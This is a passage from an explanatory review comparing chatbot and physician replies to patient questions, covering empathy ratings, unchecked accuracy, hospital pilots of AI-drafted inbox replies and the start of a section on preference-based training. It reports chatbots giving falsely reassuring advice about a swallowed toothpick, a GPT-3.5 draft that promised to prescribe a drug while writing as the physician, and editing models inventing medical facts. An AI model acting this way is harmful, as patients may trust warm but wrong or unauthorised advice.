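The research assistants who coded the replies' wording for Ruben and colleagues were not authors either, and did not know the study's aims. The chatbot's replies seemed less rushed and acknowledged patients' feelings more. They also scored higher on the three-point scale for active listening, such as referring back to details the patient had given (2.41 against 1.56), for collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42) and for structure (2.04 against 1.29). Physicians' replies were slightly more directive, and the chatbot and physicians used equal amounts of medical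 jargon.

The researchers grouped these features and tested how well they predicted the participants' empathy ratings. The groups accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' replies, and replies that were warmer, less rushed or better structured tended to score higher. The groups accounted for only 22% of the variation for the chatbot's replies.

These results also show why it is hard to hide the source of a reply. A validating sentence or an orderly set of steps can make a reply seem kinder, but it can also reveal to an experienced reader that a chatbot wrote it. Researchers who edited out such features to improve the blinding would remove part of what they wanted graders to judge.

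### Patients and specialists as judges

Ayers and colleagues noted that patients might judge empathy differently from clinicians. Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, asked both groups to rate answers to the same 100 questions. The questions came from a German website where specialists answer the public, with 20 each from trauma surgery, general surgery, ear, nose and throat medicine, paediatrics and internal medicine. GPT-4 also answered them, instructed to write as if it were a physician.

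The graders were 64 patients attending a hospital or a medical practice and 15 physicians, three from each specialty. The patients gave GPT-4 an average of 4.18 for empathy and the website's specialists 2.70. The physicians scored both higher, at 4.49 and 3.07, but the gap was almost the same, 1.42 points compared with 1.48 for the patients. Patients also thought GPT-4's answers would have helped them more, rating them 4.04 on average, compared with 2.98 for the specialists' answers.

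This is good evidence that people other than clinicians also find chatbots' answers more empathetic than those of doctors on a public website. But Armbruster and colleagues did not report whether either group could recognise GPT-4's answers, and the human answers again came from a website rather than a clinic.

Patients and specialists disagreed in a study by Ye, Zweck and colleagues (2024) at the University of Alberta. The researchers gave Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, 30 questions that physicians had already answered on a regional rheumatology website. According to The Rheumatologist, they concealed the study's purpose and the source of each answer, and did not mention AI when they recruited participants. The raters therefore had much less reason to look for a chatbot than the coauthors in the 2023 study did.

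Seventeen patients each compared ten pairs of answers, and four rheumatologists compared all 30 pairs. *Can ChatGPT-4 answer patients’ questions about rheumatology?*, a news report on the study, gives the results. The patients preferred the chatbot's answer 45% of the time and saw no significant difference in how comprehensive or readable the answers were. The rheumatologists preferred the chatbot's answer only 15% of the time. On a ten-point scale for comprehensiveness, they gave the chatbot's answers 5.52 and the physicians' answers 8.76.

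After the ratings, the researchers told participants that one answer in each pair came from AI and asked them to pick it out. The patients were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, and the rheumatologists 97%. Some of the rheumatologists' success may have come from assuming that the worse answer was the chatbot's, but that rule alone would have made them right only about 85% of the time, even if physicians had written every answer they preferred. Chatbot answers are usually longer, but these were shorter, averaging 69 words against the physicians' 99, so greater length can't have given them away. Their shortness may also partly explain why the rheumatologists found them less comprehensive.

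Specialists don't consistently prefer other specialists' answers, even within rheumatology. *ChatGPT4's proficiency in addressing patients' questions on systemic lupus erythematosus* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with rheumatologists on 95 common questions about lupus, 55 in Chinese and 40 in English. Physician's Weekly reports that the rheumatologists who graded the answers rated GPT-4's about half a point higher on a ten-point scale for both empathy and satisfaction. Patients rated the two sets of answers similarly on all six measures.

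The four studies that used both kinds of judge have no common pattern:

| | Patients' judgment | Clinicians' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Armbruster and colleagues, website questions | Chatbot much more empathetic | Chatbot much more empathetic |
| Ye and colleagues, rheumatology | Little difference overall | Physicians' answers much better overall |
| Xu and colleagues, lupus | Little difference in empathy | Chatbot slightly more empathetic |
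| Bai and colleagues, cancer treatment decisions | Physicians much more empathetic | Chatbot more empathetic |

Clinicians' ratings are therefore an unreliable substitute for patients' ratings. We can't tell from these studies when the two groups will disagree, because the questions and human writers differed, and Ye and colleagues also asked people to judge something different. Their study had only 17 patients and four specialists.

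Even the patients in these studies were rating answers to other people's questions. Ruben and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had written the post, and cited earlier research supporting this method. But someone who imagines having swallowed a toothpick is not frightened in the same way, and knows only what is in the post. The person who asked would know whether a reply addressed their real worry, whether the suggested steps were practical and whether they wanted to read 200 words at that moment. To collect those judgments, a study would need to show the original posters both replies to their question before revealing who wrote which.

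## What the quality score left unchecked

The graders in the 2023 study gave each reply a single quality rating on a scale that did not define quality. One grader could take quality to mean correctness, while another could take it to mean thoroughness or clarity. Nobody scored accuracy separately or listed any mistakes or invented facts in the replies.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledged in their limitations that graders had considered accuracy and fabrication as part of the quality rating and the overall preference, but had not assessed either one specifically. The researchers also had not validated their scales. Validating a scale means testing whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, for example by comparing it with an established one, and whether it gives consistent results.

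Howcroft and colleagues found that 14 of the 15 studies in their review measured empathy with an unvalidated scale. The exception, a study of questions about multiple sclerosis, used an established questionnaire called Consultation and Relational Empathy. The chatbot's lead in that study was 0.15, its smallest in the pooled results. But the study used only four patient emails, so the small lead may have nothing to do with the questionnaire.

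### How a mistake can survive a good score

A 200-word reply can contain a dozen correct statements and one dangerous one. A quality score for the whole reply does not show whether the grader noticed the dangerous statement or how much weight they gave it.

Averaging can hide the problem further. Suppose two graders rate a reply very good (5), while the third spots a serious mistake and rates it poor (2). The average is 4, which counted as good in the 2023 study. Only 5 of the chatbot's 195 replies averaged less than 3, but a mistake that only one grader caught would often have left the average at 3 or higher.

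Mistakes were also hard to catch. The question and two replies in each exchange averaged about 440 words, so each grader read roughly 52,000. Checking the medical claims against guidelines would have taken a long time, and the published instructions did not include this step. The questions could be about any part of the body, but the five graders together covered six fields, none of which was emergency medicine or surgery.

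Omissions are even easier to miss than false statements, because a grader has to know what a complete answer would contain. A long, orderly reply can look complete to a grader who doesn't know this.

### The swallowed toothpick

A high quality score can leave much about a reply unchecked, as the published exchange about a swallowed toothpick shows. The chatbot's reply averaged 4.67 for quality, so two graders rated its information very good and the third rated it good. The physician's reply averaged 3.33.

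The physician said that after two to six hours the toothpick had probably reached the intestines, where it would be hard to retrieve but would have little effect for now. If a stomach ache developed, the physician advised going to an emergency room and mentioning the toothpick.

The chatbot wrote that a toothpick can injure someone by sticking in the throat or puncturing the gut, but that this was unlikely with a "dull, cooked toothpick that is only 2 cm long", details that presumably came from the original post. It advised contacting a health care provider about any discomfort, such as abdominal pain, difficulty swallowing or vomiting. It added that without symptoms, it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through and there was no need for concern.

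Published cases contradict that last piece of advice. *Clinical features and endoscopic management of sharp wooden object ingestions* (Chen, Chipkin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 479 cases, 92.5% of them involving toothpicks. The object had perforated the gut or another organ in 87.5% of cases, and 24 patients (5.0%) died. Among patients who knew when they had swallowed the object, the median time to diagnosis was 14 days. An earlier review of 136 toothpick cases, summarised in *Toothpick ingestion complicated by cecal perforation*, found that symptoms began after an average of seven days. A person who feels well a few hours after swallowing a toothpick therefore can't conclude that it has gone.

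A person can even have a perforation without feeling it. *Needle in a Radiologic Haystack* (Warren, Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes a 25-year-old man who drank water with a toothpick in his mouth and then noticed it was missing. He had no symptoms, and his X-rays, CT scans and blood tests the next day showed nothing wrong. A gastroenterologist still examined him with an endoscope (a camera on a flexible tube) and found a 4 to 5 cm toothpick piercing the wall of his duodenum, the first part of the small intestine.

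But these cases greatly exaggerate the danger, because doctors write up the toothpicks that cause trouble and not the ones that pass unnoticed. Chen, Chipkin and colleagues acknowledged this selection bias. *Endoscopic removal of a toothpick perforating the sigmoid colon* cites a broader hospital series of 542 patients who had swallowed various objects. In that series, 75.6% of the objects passed on their own and 4.8% required surgery, although thin, sharp objects such as toothpicks carry a higher risk of perforation. The person on the forum also knew about the toothpick, unlike most patients in the case review. None of the 44 patients who knew about it when they first saw a doctor died.

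Specialists nevertheless treat a swallowed toothpick more seriously than either reply did. Standard endoscopy guidance classes toothpicks as sharp-pointed objects and recommends removing such objects from the stomach within 24 hours. Chen, Chipkin and colleagues advise a CT scan first. If the scan doesn't show the toothpick, they recommend an endoscopy, regardless of symptoms or how long ago the person swallowed it.

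That advice may not apply to the person on the forum. If the object really was a blunt fragment 2 cm long, it was closer to the small, blunt objects that the guidance recommends only observing when the patient has no symptoms. The chatbot's main conclusion, that serious harm was unlikely, would then be reasonable. The chatbot also used the details about size and sharpness, which the physician ignored. But it wrongly treated a lack of symptoms as evidence that the toothpick had passed.

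The physician's statement that retrieval is difficult after a few hours could also discourage someone from seeking help while it is still fairly easy. In the case review, doctors found the object within a day of swallowing in only three of the cases where it was in the digestive tract, and it was still in the stomach all three times. Warren and colleagues' patient had the object removed from the duodenum a day later. But the physician's advice to mention the toothpick, which the chatbot did not give, was valuable because about a fifth of the patients in the review saw doctors more than once before anyone worked out the cause.

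The reply with the higher quality score was more informative overall, but it also contained the more dangerous sentence. The graders may have missed that sentence, or they may have noticed it and decided that it mattered little for a short, blunt fragment. A separate rating for accuracy or safety would have made them consider it, and a written comment would have recorded why they accepted it.

### Warmer but less accurate on blood tests

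Other researchers have checked accuracy separately, and the chatbots did not always outperform physicians. In *Comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, and Le Chat with physician interpretations*, Meyer and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions and physicians' replies from Reddit about complete blood counts, a common test that measures red cells, white cells and platelets. They put the same questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat.

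All three chatbots seemed more empathetic than the physicians but interpreted the results less well. Depending on the chatbot, 51% to 64% of answers were appropriate, and 22% to 33% made the patient's condition sound more serious than it was. The chatbots' answers to complicated questions were often wrong or too general. The chatbots did consistently say that they were not medical professionals and recommend seeing one.

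This study had one of the largest empathy gaps in Howcroft and colleagues' review. A chatbot can therefore seem much kinder than forum physicians while giving worse information. Meyer and colleagues called this a "dangerous dichotomy" because people may trust a sympathetic answer and overlook its mistakes.

Blood counts may be an unusually hard test because the chatbot has to interpret particular numbers, and a slightly abnormal value often means nothing. A question about a lingering cough allows more room for sensible general advice. The chatbot's errors on blood counts also exaggerated the condition, whereas in the toothpick exchange it was too reassuring. Exaggeration is usually the safer mistake, but it can frighten people and send them to appointments they don't need.

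Chatbots have scored higher than physicians in some other studies that rated accuracy separately. Armbruster and colleagues asked specialists to score answers for correctness, potential harm, empathy and usefulness, and GPT-4 did better than the German website's physicians on all four. In the cancer study with a word limit, GPT-4 scored significantly higher than forum physicians for medical accuracy, but GPT-3.5 did not. The Hannover graders found many more factual errors in GPT-3.5's answers to drug questions than in the physicians' answers.

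The 2023 study used GPT-3.5, so that model's weaker record on accuracy is the most relevant here. Because of that record, the chatbot's 0.87-point lead in quality can't be taken as a lead in accuracy. The record doesn't show that the r/AskDocs volunteers were more accurate, though, since it comes from different questions and physicians.

### Ten ratings instead of one

The most detailed check of forum answers came in October 2026. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) developed a scoring guide that replaces a single quality rating with ten. They based it on 69 publications and advice from 23 experts, then tried it on four kinds of task, including answering questions from r/AskDocs.

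On 3 June 2025 the researchers collected the 50 most recent health questions on the forum and the most upvoted reply to each from someone labelled as a physician. In August they gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four medical practitioners then each scored all 150 replies in the ten areas, producing 6,000 ratings.

For each area, the graders chose whether they strongly disagreed, disagreed, agreed or strongly agreed that a reply did well. There was no neutral option, but they could mark an area as not applicable. They were told to begin by imagining how an expert would answer. They then started from the lowest rating and moved up only if the reply had no flaw that ruled out a higher one. The most serious flaw therefore set the rating, so correct statements could not make up for a dangerous one.

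The table shows where more than 90% of a chatbot's ratings were positive, meaning that graders agreed or strongly agreed.

| Area | What graders looked for | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct facts, in line with current clinical standards | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Safety | No harmful advice; essential actions and follow-up included | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Recognises uncertainty | Admits what is unknown; asks for missing facts | Over 90% | 90% or less |
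| Completeness | Covers every important part of the question | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Communicates clearly | Organised, concise and suited to the reader | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Empathetic | Responds to the person's feelings with respect | Over 90% | 90% or less |
| Context aware | Fits the advice to the person's circumstances | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Referencing | Cites good sources that the reader can check | 90% or less | 90% or less |
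| Follows instructions | Does what the person asked, within safe limits | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Avoids coerciveness | No manipulation, flattery or attempts to prolong the chat | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The physicians' replies had a significantly higher share of negative ratings than the chatbots' replies in every area except referencing, where the results were similar. In nine of the ten areas, at least 45% of the ratings of the physicians' replies were negative. Those nine must include accuracy, safety or both.

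The statistical tests treated the four ratings of each reply as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are, as it did with the votes in the 2023 study. But the gap is too wide for this to matter much. Even if the four ratings of each reply carried no more information than one, leaving the equivalent of 50 ratings per source, 45% negative would still be clearly higher than 10%.

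Graders also explained their ratings in comments. The most common complaint about the Reddit answers was factual errors (40 comments), followed by irrelevant or wordy material (35), missing references (33), failure to ask for clarification (22) and failure to acknowledge the person's emotions (19). Another 19 comments praised sound medical content. These totals don't separate complaints about physicians from complaints about chatbots. Chatbots could well have made some of the factual errors, because an accuracy score of just over 90% still allows nearly 20 negative ratings out of 200.

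The graders often disagreed about the exact rating. Across the four tasks, two graders chose the same option 31% to 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 59% to 80% when the researchers grouped ratings as positive, negative or not applicable. Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement that handles lopsided ratings better than Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how good or bad a reply was, but graders still differed fairly often on whether it was good at all.

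Cornelisse and colleagues included the physicians' replies as examples of what people can read on the forum, not as a benchmark of how well physicians perform. They did not verify the physicians' credentials themselves. The guide was also designed for AI answers and covers references and completeness, which a volunteer writing a quick comment has little reason to provide.

As in the 2023 study, the graders were coauthors. They did not know which chatbot had written an answer, but the researchers kept the original formatting and links, so the forum comments were probably easy to recognise. All the graders had trained in Australia. Each chatbot answered each question only once. The researchers described their comparisons as a way to generate hypotheses for later studies to test.

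Even so, the result weakens the suspicion that chatbots beat forum physicians only because nobody checks the facts. These graders judged accuracy and safety separately, under a rule that penalised serious flaws, and still rated the 2025 chatbots much more favourably than the physicians. It can't show that GPT-3.5's replies in December 2022 were accurate, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much stronger models.

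### Replies that ask questions

A doctor who doesn't know enough to answer will usually ask for more information, which is often the best first step in a conversation. But a reply that only asks how long the pain has lasted and whether there is a fever contains almost no information. A grader who sees that reply, and not the advice that comes after the patient answers, could reasonably give it a low quality score.

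For *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from iCliniq, a website where people pay to ask verified physicians questions. They selected ten at random from each of ten specialties and gave them to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a question had led to a longer discussion, they kept only the first question and the first reply.

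The physicians' first replies were often just questions, like those a doctor asks at the start of an appointment. The chatbots usually listed possible explanations from most to least likely. They often asked questions too, but rarely without also giving an answer. A grader scoring single replies would therefore have had an answer to judge from the chatbots, but often only questions from the physicians.

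These physicians' replies were not especially short. They averaged 194 words, nearly four times as many as the forum volunteers' in the 2023 study, though ChatGPT averaged 477 and Gemini 889. Asking questions first may also have led to better advice than guessing, so the physicians were not simply avoiding the problem.

Replying with questions may also have made the physicians seem colder. Two of the researchers classified the emotional content of every sentence. Thirteen of the physicians' 100 replies contained only neutral, factual language, compared with one of Gemini's and none of ChatGPT's. Burns and colleagues suggested that this might be because the physicians' replies were shorter and often consisted of questions.

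The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct or ask anyone which they preferred, so their study can't show how much a physician loses by asking questions first. The physicians may also have had information about the patients that did not appear on the public page. By this time, chatbots were less likely to say that they were not doctors. ChatGPT included this disclaimer in 10% of its replies and Gemini in 58%.

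Replies that asked questions were too rare to explain the 2023 study's result. Ruben and colleagues, who excluded such replies from their own sample, counted 12 among the 195 exchanges. Those 12 account for 36 of the 585 votes. Even if physicians wrote all 12 replies and lost all 36 votes, removing those votes would lower the chatbot's share only from 78.6% to 77.2%. If the physicians had instead won all 36, the chatbot would still have had 72.5%.

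The effect on the quality scores could have been a little larger. If all 12 replies had received the lowest score of 1, the physicians' average without them would be 3.41 instead of 3.26. The chatbot's lead would shrink from 0.87 points to about 0.72, assuming its average stayed the same. The true effect is almost certainly smaller, because a reply that asks a question can also give useful advice.

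Physicians on r/AskDocs may ask fewer questions because the posts are usually so detailed. People talking to a chatbot often reveal less at first. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on an experiment in which people described medical scenarios to leading chatbots from late 2024. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, said that the chatbots' medical knowledge was not the main problem. People tended to give information gradually, and small changes in how they described a scenario greatly changed the advice.

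To judge clarifying questions fairly, researchers would need to let the patient answer them, continue until the physician or chatbot gave advice, and have graders score the whole conversation. Graders would then give a physician credit for a question that led to better advice, and take credit from a chatbot that answered at once and missed a fact it could have asked for.

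## From forum answers to drafts in the clinic

Ayers and colleagues proposed that chatbots draft replies for clinicians to edit, and called for randomised trials of the effects on replies, burnout and patients. The journal published the article with an invited commentary by Li, Kumar and Chen. Lipsky (2023) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Might Help Clinicians Answer Patient Questions* that the three commentators asked what physician would not welcome help with progress notes, insurance forms and messages.

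Jonathan Chen, one of the three, was more guarded in an interview with Stanford Medicine. He said that ChatGPT makes things up and sounds confident doing it, and that he told trainees not to use such models as a medical reference yet. He wanted researchers to evaluate how using the systems affects patients and clinicians, rather than the systems themselves. The forum study had not evaluated those effects, but several hospitals began to within months.

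### How a draft reaches the clinician

Most of the hospitals used a tool built into Epic Systems' patient-record software. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked at Stanford. When a message arrived, GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own instructions. The software added the patient's message, the last clinic note and a few facts from the record, such as age and allergies. GPT-4 then wrote a reply.

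The information these systems use from a patient's record varies by hospital and type of message. In New York, the system used recent test results for questions about results and the medication list for refill requests. The Mayo Clinic built its own system for radiation oncology. According to *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, that system can also use diagnoses, treatment plans and family history.

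The clinician sees the draft beside the patient's message and can start from it or from a blank reply. At the University of California San Diego, drafts usually appeared within a minute. By default, replies there ended with a note saying that part of the message was generated automatically and that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes some of the San Diego drafts. One patient's knee had improved but their elbow hurt. The 103-word draft said it was good to hear about the knee, mentioned that the elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy, and explained where test results would appear. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and rewrote the rest, shortening the reply to 59 words. The physician wrote that an X-ray was unlikely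 to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow, and that an examination should come first.

### How often clinicians used the drafts

Garcia and colleagues followed 162 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it in 20% of their replies on average. In primary care, pharmacists did so 44% of the time, and physicians and advanced practice providers 15%. The 20% average gives every clinician equal weight, however few replies they wrote. The average clinician used 8.6 of 59.4 drafts, so clinicians used only about 14% of all available drafts.

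Use was similar in New York. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the model. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

A Dutch hospital reported a much higher figure. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians in Groningen, who started from the draft 58% of the time. But only 43% of the replies that began as drafts (227 replies, or about a quarter of the total) matched the draft by at least 10% on a measure of shared words. The cut-off may be too strict, because a second measure found considerable overlap in many of the replies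 below it. Even so, starting from a draft evidently did not mean that a clinician found much of it useful.

Clinicians want to say different things from what the model drafts. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared model drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. On one set of real messages, drafts from three small models without special training contained an average of 26% of the clinician's reply, and the clinician would have kept an average of 7% of the draft.

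Larger or specially trained models did better. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the best ones reduced expected editing by 25% to 26%. These scores may understate how useful a draft is, because any departure from one clinician's reply counts as an edit, even if another clinician would have sent the draft as written. The models were especially poor at asking patients for more information.

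### Time spent reading and replying

The San Diego evaluation is the closest of these to the trial that Ayers and colleagues wanted, and Christopher Longhurst co-wrote both the evaluation and their earlier study. Fifty-two primary care physicians volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to receive drafts immediately and the other 27 to receive them three weeks later. They also tracked 70 colleagues who neither volunteered nor received drafts. In total, they analysed 10,679 replies.

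The table compares the results with those from Stanford and Groningen. The Stanford researchers compared the same clinicians before and during the pilot. In Groningen, the researchers compared replies that kept at least 10% of the draft with replies written from scratch.

| | Reading | Writing | Length of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tai-Seale and colleagues, San Diego | 21.8% longer | 5.9% shorter (not significant) | 17.9% longer |
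| Garcia and colleagues, Stanford | 6.7 seconds longer (not significant) | 5.1 seconds longer (not significant) | Not measured |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, Groningen | 53 seconds with a draft, 34 without | 74 seconds with a draft, 88 without | 54 words with a draft, 34 without |

In San Diego and Groningen, clinicians spent longer reading when they had drafts, presumably because they had to read the draft as well as the message. Without drafts, the San Diego physicians typically took about 26 seconds to read a message and 70 to reply. With drafts, they spent an estimated six or so more seconds reading and roughly four fewer writing. In Groningen, the median total time was 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, and the difference was not significant.

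Tai-Seale and colleagues designed their study to detect a 20% reduction in the time physicians spent answering messages. The confidence interval for writing time runs from a 16.6% reduction to a 6.2% increase, so the drafts probably did not reduce writing time by as much as 20%.

The drafts may not fully explain the increase in reading time. In the group that had to wait, the median reading time rose from 25 to 29 seconds before anyone had seen a draft. The effect on reply length is clearer. The median reply grew from 214 to 304 characters among physicians who got drafts at once, while it shrank from 276 to 252 among those still waiting.

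The Groningen comparison probably makes the drafts look better than they are, because clinicians chose when to use them and presumably did so when the draft was good. The New York study did find that turnaround was 6.76% faster. But the system there also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to review.

### Burnout

The most encouraging result came from a pilot at Stanford, where clinicians' average rating of the mental burden of their work fell from 61 before the pilot to 47 after it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4.

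The drafts are unlikely to explain all of this. The average clinician in the pilot used fewer than two drafts a week, and the time spent on messages did not fall. The study had no control group, and only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed the survey both times. Those who did may have used more drafts than their colleagues, or liked them more. They also knew the pilot's purpose and had expected it to help.

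Drafts could still make the work feel easier without making it faster, if the hard part is starting a reply. One San Diego physician said the drafts put more empathy into a response "without me taking time to type it all out". Others found them "too nice and wordy" or said they created more work. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, many clinicians elsewhere also felt that drafts reduced their burden, although measured time savings were inconsistent. A randomised trial that surveyed clinicians with and without drafts could distinguish this relief from enthusiasm for a new tool. The San Diego article did not report on burnout.

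### Mistakes that editing has to catch

The proposal depends on clinicians noticing errors in the drafts. Medical Economics reports on an experiment published in *Digital Medicine* in which most of the primary care physicians missed serious mistakes in AI-generated drafts. A San Diego physician worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload". Careful checking takes time, so a clinic that expects drafts to save time may encourage clinicians to check less.

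Drafts in a clinic can also go wrong in a way that forum answers can't, because the model writes as the patient's own doctor. In *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record* (2024), Baxter, Longhurst and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 fifty angry or unhappy messages that patients had sent to the San Diego health system. One patient demanded Lasix, a drug that makes the body shed fluid, and complained about poor communication. A staff member had apologised and passed the request to a doctor, but GPT-3.5, told to answer as the physician, wrote that it would prescribe the drug.

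When a patient threatened to complain to medical boards, the chatbot encouraged the patient to file the complaint. The clinic sent that patient no written reply but dealt with the prescription the same day. Staff telephoned other upset patients or arranged visits for them. A grader comparing written replies would not see these actions.

Much less is known about what patients think of the edited replies. The San Diego, Stanford and Groningen evaluations measured what clinicians did and thought, and Tai-Seale and colleagues called for research on whether patients notice and appreciate the extra length and empathy. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* also describes research on patients' preferences as lacking. A note disclosing the use of AI might make patients think less of a reply, since people in the experiment by Ruben and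 colleagues rated the same text as less empathetic when they thought a chatbot had written it.

The trials that Ayers and colleagues called for have been slow to appear. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, the July 2026 review, searched for studies published up to March 2025 and found no randomised trial of how language models affect communication between physicians and patients. The San Diego study was partly randomised, but it measured time and length rather than patients' experience or health.

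### When the clinician writes and the model edits

A hospital could also reverse the roles, with the physician writing the reply and the model making it warmer. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) tried this with 163 messages from Mayo Clinic patients who had had prostate cancer surgery. The physicians' replies averaged 66 words. Four language models rewrote each reply, with instructions to add empathy and keep the meaning.

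Two of these models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, also acted as judges and could declare a tie. They rated the edited reply as more empathetic than the original in over 90% of cases, whichever model edited it. This is weaker evidence than ratings by patients. When the researchers compared the judges' assessments with those of three patients, the alignment scores were only 0.57 and 0.55, where 1 is complete agreement.

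The researchers then used a model to break each reply into separate medical facts and identify which facts the editing had removed or added. The physicians' replies contained 934 facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 92% of them, and about 9% of the facts in its edited replies were new. The other three models kept 78% to 80%, and 21% to 25% of the facts in their edited replies were new.

Two urologists read the replies edited by one of the weaker models, Llama 3.1, and flagged 32 of the 163 for possible inventions or inaccuracies. In 13 cases, the model had recommended follow-up that the physician had not. In 11, it had made a clinical assumption or a factual error. The rest included false reassurance, needless alarm and unsolicited advice, such as using a more cushioned seat.

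Two findings are directly relevant to the forum comparison. First, the models added the most to short replies. When the physician had written fewer than 200 characters, the edited version contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts, depending on the model. Second, asking for more empathy made the edited replies less faithful to the physician's. With the ordinary instruction, 91% of the facts in Gemini's edited replies came from the physician, compared with 78% when the researchers asked for extreme empathy. At least some of the warmth in a long chatbot reply may therefore come with medical claims that a physician would not have made.

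Gemini did better with stricter instructions that specified what it must not add. It kept 99% of the physicians' facts, and 93% of the facts in the edited replies came from the originals. The edited replies were still more empathetic than the physicians', though less so than with the looser instructions. But the researchers tested the stricter instructions on only the 14 general medical questions.

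Luo and colleagues also had Gemini answer those questions without the physician's reply, and its answers contained only 39% of the physician's facts. They treat this as a failure of direct drafting, but a model can't preserve facts it wasn't given, and its different answers may also have been correct. The stronger argument for having a model edit the physician's reply is that the physician has already decided what to tell the patient. Editing is unlikely to save much time, though, because the physician must write the reply and then check the model's changes.

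### Which advantages survived

Small and colleagues in New York provide the fairest comparison with the forum result, because the physicians there judged drafts without knowing who had written them. The health system was still testing the tool without showing its drafts to staff, so the drafts could not have influenced the staff's own replies.

On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 scored 3.53 for information quality and the staff scored 3.41, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 2023 study, the chatbot led by 0.87 points in quality. GPT-4 had a significant lead in communication style, 3.70 to 3.38, but it was far smaller than the chatbot's 1.50-point lead in empathy on the forum. The overall preference for the chatbot also nearly disappeared, with judges saying they would rather start from the reply than from a blank page for 69% of GPT-4's replies and 65% of the staff's.

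When judges marked replies down for content, the staff's were more often incomplete and GPT-4's were more often irrelevant. The judges also agreed little with one another, at 0.11 on information and 0.01 on whether a reply was usable, where 1 is perfect agreement. A draft that suits one physician may be useless to another, which could help explain why clinicians in the live pilots ignored so many drafts.

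Small and colleagues' sample probably favoured GPT-4. They left out about a third of the messages they reviewed because judges could not assess the replies without outside information such as laboratory values. The remaining messages were more self-contained, like forum posts. By contrast, a model used by Luo and colleagues classified 91% of their 163 messages as needing information from the patient's record.

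The advantage in tone held up better. Lipsky had chosen to believe that physicians would be more empathetic than ChatGPT towards patients they knew, but Small and colleagues were surprised to find that staff did not use what they knew about their patients to seem warmer. In San Diego, one physician kept a draft's pleasantries about a holiday weekend and a trip to Thailand but rewrote its advice about a prescription so that it mentioned the risk of side effects.

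*Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, an analysis of drafts in primary care, found many expressions of respect, but the drafts often lacked suitable follow-up questions, information the patients needed or a response to their emotions. A polite opening can raise a reply's empathy score even if the reply shows no understanding of what is upsetting the patient.

The difference in length also appeared in the clinic, so it does not seem to come from the forum alone. The replies that Seegmiller and colleagues took from a hospital's portal averaged 55 words, almost the same as the forum volunteers' 52. The researchers also paid clinicians to write ideal replies to real messages without the usual time pressure, and those averaged 53 words. Many clinicians apparently think short replies are good, which would explain why they cut drafts down or ignored them.

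All the live evaluations used models from 2023 and 2024, and better drafts are now possible. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote each one. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Systems that the institution managed itself, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to spend less effort editing them. The newer systems' lead was largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness. The study did not measure editing time, and in the earlier pilots, drafts that clinicians liked had not reliably saved them time.

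## Grader preference as a target for training chatbots

Ayers and colleagues asked their graders which of two responses was better. Companies that build chatbots ask paid workers much the same question and use the answers as training data. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT this way before the researchers gave it the forum questions, so the 2023 study partly measured how well that training had worked.

### How comparisons train a chatbot

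*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to build InstructGPT, a model closely related to ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
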